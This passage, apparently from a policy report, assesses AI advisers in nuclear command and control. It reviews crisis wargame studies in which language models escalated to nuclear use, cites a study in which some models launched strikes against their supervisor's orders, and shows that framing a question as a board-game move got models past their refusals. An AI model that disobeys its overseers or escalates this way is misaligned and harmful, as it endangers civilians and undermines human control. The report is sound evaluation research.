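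Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a country is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate automatically may be easier to believe, since no leader has to decide at the last moment to carry it out. If so, a government might want its opponent to think its nuclear forces are more automated than they are. The opponent might be deterred, or it might put its own forces on higher alert or automate them.

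Making the software more accurate doesn't help if the opponent can't see the improvement. A government can lower this risk by explaining what its advisers do and who checks them, and by contacting the other side quickly after an accident. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could serve that purpose.

### Catching false alarms and gaining time

NORAD's staff had many warnings to filter even in 1980. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine warning conferences in the 18 months to June of that year, or about seven a day. These followed either a real sensor detection or a change operators had made to the sensors' settings. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America.

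AI could reduce this load. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other tools could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor is behaving oddly. The last of these directly addresses technical faults, which have caused several past alarms.

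In the earlier example, suppose a filter cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% without missing any more attacks. False alerts fall from 999 to about 100 per 100,000 cases, and the chance that a single alert is real rises from 9% to about 50%. Officers would have more reason to take each alert seriously. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one, and a good filter would help prevent that.

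But people would also be more likely to believe the false alarms that remain. These would tend to be unusual ones, like the reflections of 1983, for which developers have few examples. A filter might also remove a real attack that looks unusual. An assessor should therefore ask for the rates of both missed attacks and false alarms, and check whether operators can still see what the filter removed.

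AI advisers should be compared fairly with simpler fixes. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD changed the format of its test message and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. These changes addressed the fault that had occurred, and none of them required AI.

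The other possible benefit is more time. When the Pentagon phoned Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, about a false report of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. If software sorts the data a minute faster, someone like Odom has another minute to question it. But software can't make radar detect a missile before it comes into range, and commanders could cancel the gain by expecting a faster decision.

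Leaders can gain much more time if they don't feel they have to decide before the missiles land. Durkalec and colleagues suggest that self-repairing communications and better defences could make leaders more confident that their forces would survive an attack and still receive orders. A president who trusts that retaliation will still be possible after an attack has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This would help more than a faster summary, but it depends on hardware and on the president believing assurances that the forces could still respond.

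AI can also help before a crisis begins. Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight* that AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, while humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officers can spend a week of an exercise challenging an AI agent's analysis, but they would not have time to do that during a missile attack.

### Whether an AI adviser differs from a human one

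Podvig raises an objection to treating AI advisers as special. Leaders have relied on computer-processed information for decades, and AI may differ from older computers only in degree. Human advisers also mislead presidents, leave out options and press for quick answers. If nobody demands nuclear surety from the national security adviser, it is fair to ask why software that does part of the same job should need it.

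The objection has some historical support, because nuclear warning relied on systems whose behaviour nobody could fully explain long before language models. Conventional computers and a cheap chip caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980. NORAD's commander admitted that the exact failure in 1979 could not be reproduced, and Brown told Carter that engineers had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

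One reply is that AI advisers share errors. Human advisers do too, especially when they have read the same briefing, but they have different training, temperaments and rivalries. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Avin and Amadae describe inputs that an attacker designs to make a trained model reliably give a wrong answer, and an input that fools one copy is likely to fool the others. This reply is convincing if several offices use the same model or data, but much weaker otherwise. In 1985 GAO listed it as a problem that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. Standardising them would have made their screens easier to compare, but might also have removed a way to notice mistakes.

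The reply about speed is weaker for warning than for planning. SAC's screen went from showing two missiles to showing 200 in 18 seconds without any AI, and the slowest steps were human ones. In planning, when staff take hours to prepare an option, someone has time to object. A tool that produces the option in two minutes removes that time unless commanders deliberately restore it.

Scale is the best reason to treat some AI advisers differently from human ones. A human adviser briefs one room, where people usually know whose opinion they are hearing, but a language model can draft reports for thousands of analysts in several agencies, and its wording can pass through many hands before it reaches a president. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events. He wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative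 AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. Scale is a much weaker reason when few people use the model and staff label its work.

The comparison with older computers also doesn't show that AI advisers can do without strict assurance. After the false alarms, NORAD added checks on outgoing messages and built a facility where engineers could test software away from the live warning system. Nobody excused the faults on the grounds that human advisers also make mistakes.

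## Testing what language models recommend in a crisis

Since 2024, researchers have tested language models in invented crises to see which options they choose or recommend. The results depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in almost every run of one experiment, but in another it was one of eight models that each chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers. A published score is weak evidence about a particular adviser unless the test resembles the adviser's job. Few tests do, since in most of them the model plays a national leader rather than an adviser.

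### The 2024 experiments

Later researchers reused the designs of three studies from 2024, though the studies' findings are dated because developers have since replaced all the models involved.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of relations between eight invented countries. They compared five models, with a single model playing all eight countries in each simulation. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases, a country used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, which would be an odd choice for an adviser because it lacks the usual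 training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked them directly for the decision.

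In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues let five models answer in their own words, which is closer to how staff would use them. Answers to the same question differed far more than rephrasing would explain. They differed less when the researchers asked for a response to a specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense. This suggests that asking an adviser narrow questions is safer than asking "what should we do?"

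### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In the best-known recent experiment, described in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. There were 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

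In 95% of the games, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher step on the list. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The 95% figure slightly overstates how often models used nuclear weapons, because it also counts a model that only threatened an opponent's cities or prepared to attack them, which are two of the higher steps.

All-out nuclear war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, and the simulation's accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Under that rule, a nuclear-level move has a 5–15% chance of going one to three steps further than the player intended.

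GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. An assessor who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it safe. Payne concedes that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. In one scenario, players learn that the enemy is about to strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that launches after reading this may just be following instructions.

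The scoring also favoured escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. A player that conceded lost territory and got nothing in return, which helps explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, a result Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. Real leaders sometimes concede because they would rather lose a territory than a city, and the scoring gave that preference little weight.

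### Asking models for a recommendation

Other researchers have asked models what a country should do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built two such tests with the company Scale AI. For the earlier one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short scenarios and varied the countries to produce 66,473 questions. Of the seven models they tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The escalation questions were about military force in general, so the results don't show how readily a model would suggest a nuclear option.

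The follow-up is the largest public test of models as nuclear advisers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) told eight models that each was "an advisor on nuclear decision-making" and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the 151 scenarios were about escalation and required a model to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

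The models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons but fairly often chose to threaten their use. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8% of answers from the Chinese model ERNIE and 23% from GLM, another Chinese model. The models' inconsistency is more worrying. The researchers put every question to each model five times with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could get opposite advice.

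*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a far more extreme set-up. Nine models advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game, where launching always won and the opponent could not retaliate. The prompt included the words "leadership expects you to WIN" and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model faced three versions of the situation in four languages, 30 times each. Five of the nine launched in most runs of every version, even when their side was already winning comfortably. The other four held back in at least some versions.

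GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments described so far, and its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Test | Role of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Crossed the nuclear line in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader | Crossed it in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Adviser, multiple choice | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |

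### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count answers. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns and had two players, so it involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, the chance of at least one nuclear choice in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or 47%. At 5% per choice it would be 80%, and at 10% it would be 96%. Choices in a real game are not independent, because one side's escalation provokes the other, but the calculation shows how a model with a low rate per answer can have a high rate per game. Under the same assumption of independence, if staff asked an adviser with a 2% rate for options 200 times during a three-day crisis, there would be a 98% chance of at least one nuclear recommendation.

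Models' choices can also diverge further from people's as a crisis game goes on. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round but only 16–33% in the second, when every model chose more severe actions than before. The students escalated too, so the increase alone isn't evidence of a fault. The models' explanations mostly stressed cooperation and stability, so someone who read only those might not have noticed how severe the actions were.

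The wording of a prompt can matter more than the facts of the crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs in which its side was already winning. The rate rose to 93% when the prompt also told the model to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37% when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. A safety reviewer would probably not object to an instruction to reason in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland, also reports that language and framing changed how much models escalated. Framing the dispute in terms of law and self-determination greatly reduced escalation.

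Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as good news. They reran part of Rivera's simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times per setting. When they had the model write private notes on de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

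Elbaum and Panter's result shows that a developer can halve an adviser's escalation with fewer than 50 extra words. But if so few words can do that, a different 50 might double it, and an officer in a crisis won't choose words as carefully as a researcher. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the calmer model may have given better advice or may only have been more timid.

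Jensen and colleagues added sentences to their scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect. Across all models, the share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

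Results for one model version are a poor guide to the next. In Touchent's evenly balanced situation, with English prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. All three come from the same company, so a claim that "Claude" passed a test is uninformative unless it names the version. More capable models aren't reliably more cautious either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

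Patterns by country aren't consistent between tests. The models in the 2025 benchmark often recommended more force to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the 2026 test, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of any nuclear-armed state. The two tests used different models, questions and measures, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the reversal.

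### Playing a leader and advising one

Rivera and colleagues distinguished agents that advise people from agents that act on their own, and tested only the second kind. They thought advising was probably safer, but warned that officials might carry out an agent's proposals with little thought. Measuring the extent to which people do this requires experiments on people.

An agent playing a leader probably looks more dangerous than an adviser would. Its instructions usually give it something to win. It also has to respond to the results of its own earlier moves, so one escalation leads to the next, whereas a commander can reject an adviser's bad recommendation before anything happens.

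On the other hand, the player and the adviser share the same training. In Payne's games, Claude and Gemini discussed limited nuclear strikes as ordinary bargaining tools. If a model did the same in briefings, it could make a nuclear option sound routine without recommending it. None of the experiments described here tested the same model in both roles in the same crisis. Payne has published the simulation's code, so someone could fairly easily add an adviser version in which a person or a second model makes the final choice.

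In the tests by Touchent and Jensen and colleagues, the model was called an adviser but still had to pick one action from a fixed list. A decision-support agent at STRATCOM would spend most of its time summarising reports, comparing options and answering follow-up questions. It could mislead a commander with a false summary without recommending anything. The agent that counts one faulty data feed as two sensors would pass every test in this section.

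Fixed lists of options also leave out sensible advice. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. Most of the alternatives they gave were listed options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original lists had no option to ask for more information, which is often the best advice when a warning is doubtful.

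### What an assessor can conclude from a score

A good score shows that a model rarely recommended nuclear options under the test's conditions, not that its advice was right. A model that always recommended restraint would get a perfect score, but it would also play down a real attack. Consistency doesn't guarantee good advice either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the 2026 benchmark but also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of escalation answers.

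A model's restraint may also depend on how plainly the question is about nuclear use. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Military planning language could have a similar effect, since planners tend to write about "options" and "effects" more than about bombing cities.

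A bad score is more useful than a good one, provided the prompt was realistic. One nuclear recommendation in response to an ordinary staff question proves that the model can make one, which a thousand good answers could not rule out. A nuclear threat isn't always bad advice, because deterrence depends on threats, so an assessor who finds a high rate of threats should ask the developer to explain it. Switching between nuclear and non-nuclear advice when nothing in the question has changed is much harder to excuse.

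Before quoting any score, an assessor should read the raw questions and answers. In one worked example from the 2026 benchmark, the texts for "no intervention" and "high intervention" are swapped, so "no intervention" describes a military attack. This may only be a misprint in the paper. The researchers have released their data, so the assessor can check.

### A test closer to real use

A better test would run the agent as staff will use it, with the same model version, instructions, databases and tools. Jensen and colleagues themselves warn that such a system may behave differently from the model alone. The test team would give the agent a file of reports on an invented crisis and have an officer question it from a script. The officer would ask what has happened, how likely that account is to be correct, what the options are and what is missing from the file.

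The main weakness of existing benchmarks is that nobody can say what the right answer is. For example, experts may disagree about whether to threaten an opponent. A test team that writes the file describing the crisis avoids this problem by asking about facts it already knows, such as how many independent sensors detected a launch. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found models more reliable at picking out facts than at weighing them and deciding. The team should therefore score those tasks separately, so that good summaries don't hide poor judgement.

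Most of the information would come from changing one thing at a time and comparing the answers:

| Change to the case | What a sound adviser should do |
|---|---|
| Reword the question, reorder the reports or change the language | Give the same assessment and options |
| Tell the agent that the president needs an answer in two minutes | Answer more briefly, with the same assessment |
| Tell the agent that the commander favours a strike | Keep the same assessment and still list the alternatives |
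| Add a second report that repeats the first | Identify the shared source and stay equally confident |
| Add a report from an independent sensor that confirms the launch | Become more confident |
| Add a report from an independent sensor that shows nothing | Become much less confident |
| Remove a key report | Say what is missing and offer waiting as an option |

An agent that is always cautious would fail this test because it wouldn't respond to the independent confirmation. An agent that becomes more alarmed whenever someone mentions a deadline would also fail.

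Experienced staff officers should work through the same files without the agent. They will make mistakes too, and an assessor needs their results to tell whether the agent is worse than the people it would help. Jensen and colleagues had no such comparison and recommend making one.

The team should also run each case many times. If an agent suggests a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, and five runs will still miss it a third of the time. Certification might need far more runs. The cases should stay unpublished because a developer could otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The full set of questions from the 2025 benchmark was not released for this reason. The team would need to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or someone edits its instructions, because in Touchent's experiment one added sentence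 more than doubled the launch rate.

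## Measuring how far people follow machine advice

A bad recommendation from an AI adviser does no harm if the officer who reads it rejects it, so an assessor needs to know how often officers would reject bad advice. The few experiments on military personnel suggest that they defer to machines less than critics fear. But those experiments used tasks much simpler than judging a nuclear crisis, and no study has observed national leaders during such a crisis. An assessor will therefore have to use exercises to measure how much people rely on a particular tool.

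People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Either could be disastrous in a warning centre, where an officer might pass on a tool's false alarm or ignore a tool that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

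### What makes people accept or reject advice

Two papers review the earlier research and add experiments of their own: Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, and Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. Together they point to these conditions:

| Condition | Usual effect on reliance |
|---|---|
| Little time | More |
| A hard task or heavy workload | More |
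| Skill at the task | Less |
| Knowledge of AI | Rises with a little knowledge, falls with a lot |
| A description of the adviser as well tested | More |
| A long record of accuracy | More, even when the tool is wrong |
| A recent failure | Less, even if the tool is normally reliable |
| High stakes | Less |

In a nuclear crisis, officers would have little time and a heavy workload, and the stakes would be as high as possible. Time pressure and workload affect trust in the opposite direction from high stakes, so nobody can work out from general principles whether officers would trust an AI adviser too much or too little.

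A tool's past accuracy can make staff less likely to catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and staff catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of its answers mislead them. If the developer cuts the error rate to 2% but staff relax and catch only 20% of errors, 1.6% of answers will mislead them, so a fivefold cut in the tool's errors reduces misleading answers by only a fifth.

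*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is more hopeful, and suggests that automation bias will become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Both claims could be true, because people learn where AI tends to fail as they gain general knowledge of it, but if they use one reliable tool for months, they also learn that it is usually right.

### The nine-country experiment

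Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents.

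Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, and randomly made its advice right or wrong. These variations produced eight kinds of advice, plus a control condition with none.

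People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. That figure understates the adviser's influence, because the advice would have agreed with their first answer about half the time. If people switched only when the advice disagreed with them, they switched in nearly half of those cases. Switching wasn't always a mistake, though, since half the advice was right.

The AI label mattered less than one might expect. A well-tested human analyst changed more minds than a well-tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still in training, the algorithm changed more minds than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest people may prefer even a half-finished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst.

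As predicted, people with some AI background were the most likely to switch after an AI recommendation. With other factors held constant, they switched 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Skill at the task also made people more independent. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong. The most skilled people also switched more often for the well-tested algorithm (about 20% of the time) than for the unfinished one (16%).

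The most useful result for an assessor is that a sentence about testing changed how people used advice, even though the quality of the advice was the same. If a contractor tells STRATCOM's staff in a briefing that an agent is "extensively tested", that description may lead them to rely on it more, even for questions it was never tested on.

### Cadets and serving personnel

Members of the public may not respond as nuclear staff would, so Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

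The cadets behaved roughly as an assessor would want officers to behave. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an unfinished one, and whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference.

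Military training may explain this, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it.

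Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably misleading. Only about half the trials included correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The study counted advice as followed only if someone changed an answer to match it, and its totals suggest that people who were right from the start, and had nothing to change, were counted as rejecting the advice.

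Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments that tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

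The result challenges the claim that officers approve whatever a machine recommends. But officers can prefer human intelligence to AI intelligence without catching the AI's mistakes, and those who approve fewer AI-recommended strikes could still approve the wrong ones. A fuller explanation that makes officers more willing to approve a strike helps only if the AI is right, and does harm if it is wrong.

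A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, wondered whether people behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The reader cited reports from Gaza that some operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. If so, observing individual operators would miss the main cause. The machine's errors still get through when operators follow an order to accept anything above a set score, even though those operators aren't showing automation bias.

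The Australian Army Research Centre reports a third possibility, that people may not consider an AI tool's data at all. Its researchers put participants through realistic simulations and recorded what they did, whereas earlier studies relied only on surveys. An adviser that staff ignore poses little direct danger, but it provides none of the benefits that justified buying it.

Senior officers' views are less well documented than junior officers' behaviour. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight. But the survey recorded only what officers said they wanted, and under a deadline they might rely on a tool that met none of these conditions.

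### The Patriot shootdowns

Accidents show what can happen when officers have to decide under a deadline. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One missile hit a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and another hit a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot.

Horowitz and Kahn, who draw partly on the British accident report, attribute the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones both failed, and established practice favoured the automatic settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained mainly to recognise general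 kinds of threat and too little to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew's situation resembled a warning officer's in some ways. They saw a processed label instead of a plane, had very little time, and believed that hesitating could get them killed. The organisation had taught them to rely on the machine, so automation bias was not solely to blame.

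Rejecting a machine's advice can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Distrust of the machine looked like caution in the Israeli experiments, where it led to fewer strikes, but on the Vincennes it led to a strike.

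### Advice that comes with an argument

In the aircraft experiments, the adviser offered only a label, "friendly" or "enemy". A language model can give reasons, answer objections and rephrase a point until the listener accepts it. Experiments on political opinions have shown that chatbots can change people's minds in conversation. These experiments are only indirect evidence of how a trained officer with other sources and colleagues to consult would respond.

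Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that the sophistication that reduces a model's routine errors also makes it better at misleading people. He worries most about overconfidence, which might lead leaders to believe that an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. The conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. Both warnings are plausible, but neither work shows how often a model would persuade a commander of something false.

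An assessor could measure how far officers follow machine advice by giving them a false assessment in three versions: the bare conclusion, the conclusion with a written explanation, and the conclusion from an agent they can question. If far more officers accept it after questioning the agent, the conversation is making them less accurate. The assessor should also run all three versions with a correct assessment, because an explanation should help people accept good advice too.

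### Keeping the final say

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that AI can change how governments decide to go to war even if a person makes every final decision, a possibility these experiments barely touch. In their account, intelligence staff use AI to interpret threats, predict what an adversary will do and compare possible responses, and leaders then receive conclusions they can't check. Because a language model writes as if it had reasoned about the problem, leaders may treat its output as a considered judgement and defer to it. In a nuclear crisis, they might still be formally in charge but do little more than endorse what the machine produced.

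Erskine and Miller add that officials may lose skills they no longer practise. An analyst who has spent years editing AI assessments might not be able to write one from raw reports when the tool fails. And if the AI tools of the 18 organisations in the American intelligence community produce conflicting assessments, a president might receive a single compromise assessment that hides the conflict.

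This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and some researchers expect the opposite. In a collection introduced by Erskine and Miller's article, the philosopher Karina Vold suggests that AI could improve strategic reasoning by narrowing down the options, helping commanders picture a situation and making up for human fatigue. But narrowing down the options can also exclude a good one.

An override button is weak evidence of control. Suppose a president rejects the strike an AI agent recommends and chooses a smaller one from the agent's list. An observer would record an override, even though the agent still set the options. To detect this influence, an assessor has to compare whole discussions, including which possibilities people raised and which questions they asked.

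### How a nuclear crisis differs

A nuclear crisis would differ from these experiments in ways that could make reliance either stronger or weaker:

- **The decision.** An aircraft is either friendly or not, while an opponent's intentions may be unclear even to the opponent. People may rely more on advice they can't check.
- **The order of events.** Participants in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone who reads an agent's summary first may never form an independent view to compare it with.
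- **The record.** Advice that is randomly right or wrong gives people no reason to become complacent. A tool that STRATCOM's staff had used successfully for a year might.
- **The chain of people.** Each participant decided alone. A president hears advice from a commander who heard it from staff, any of whom might catch an error or add confidence to it.
- **The stakes.** Nobody in an experiment fears that millions of people will die because of their answer. That fear might make leaders more careful, or so stressed that they grasp at any clear recommendation.

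Simulations can reproduce some of these conditions. The European Leadership Network (2026) describes a workshop in which members of its younger professionals' network used a prototype nuclear-crisis simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. This is closer to the real task than identifying aircraft, but it can't reproduce the fear people would feel in a real crisis, and the participants weren't the people who would make the decisions in one.

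Historical false alarms are also weak evidence of how people would respond to a language model. Stanislav Petrov and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 showed encouraging restraint in rejecting false warnings, but they were judging reports from sensors and computers, not a fluent written assessment.

### Measuring reliance in an exercise

An exercise can't show what a president would do, but it can show how much a particular tool moves the staff who brief the president. The simplest measurement compares decisions with and without the tool. The exercise team gives similar groups of officers the same crisis and varies only the advice:

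| Group | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | How well they do now |
| Staff with the tool | How much the tool changes their decisions, speed and confidence |
| Staff with the same advice, presented as a human analyst's | Whether they react to the machine or to the advice |
| The tool alone | Whether staff improve its answers or make them worse |

Lushenko cites research that found people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. If that happens with an AI adviser in nuclear command and control, the person in the loop isn't working as a safeguard.

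Observers should also count how many alternatives each group discusses and how often someone asks for the original sensor data. If groups with the tool reach the same decision as groups without it but consider half as many alternatives, that gives some support to Erskine and Miller's concern, even if nobody made a mistake.

The second measurement is how many planted errors the staff detect. Staff should be able to catch some errors by checking data they can easily see, and others only by calling another office. One of the errors could be the double-counted sensor feed. To test for errors of omission, the team can set the tool not to report a real threat. Most errors should come after a long run of correct answers, because a tool that fails in the first ten minutes puts people on guard. Some sessions should contain no errors, because officers who know that every exercise contains them will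 look harder than they would at work.

An exercise can reveal dangerous reliance on machine advice with fairly few planted errors, but it can hardly rule it out. If officers catch 20 out of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 planted errors without a miss, and more if the same few officers handled them all.

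The third measurement is the rate and quality of overrides. The rate is misleading by itself, as an invented example shows. Two teams each receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each team overrides 20:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 of 180 | 18 of 180 |

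Team A uses the tool well, but Team B overrides 10% of the tool's advice at random, so it catches errors only by chance. A contractor who reported only the override rate could present both teams as equally independent.

Each override also needs a recorded reason, because a correct override based on a hunch may not happen next time. The team should review accepted recommendations the same way, noting whether anyone opened the underlying reports first. Acceptance within seconds is fine for a routine maintenance summary but alarming for a judgement that an attack is under way.

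Differences in rank can distort all these figures. Lushenko notes that people may trust AI because they see others trusting it, and that leaders shape how their subordinates adopt it. Junior officers who freely override a tool might stop once a general praises it. The team can test this by having the senior officer endorse the tool's wrong assessment in some sessions and stay silent in others.

An exercise in a tool's first month measures how new users behave. The team should repeat it after staff have used the tool for several months, and include a session without the tool to find out whether staff can still do the work.

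## Applying nuclear surety requirements to a language-model adviser

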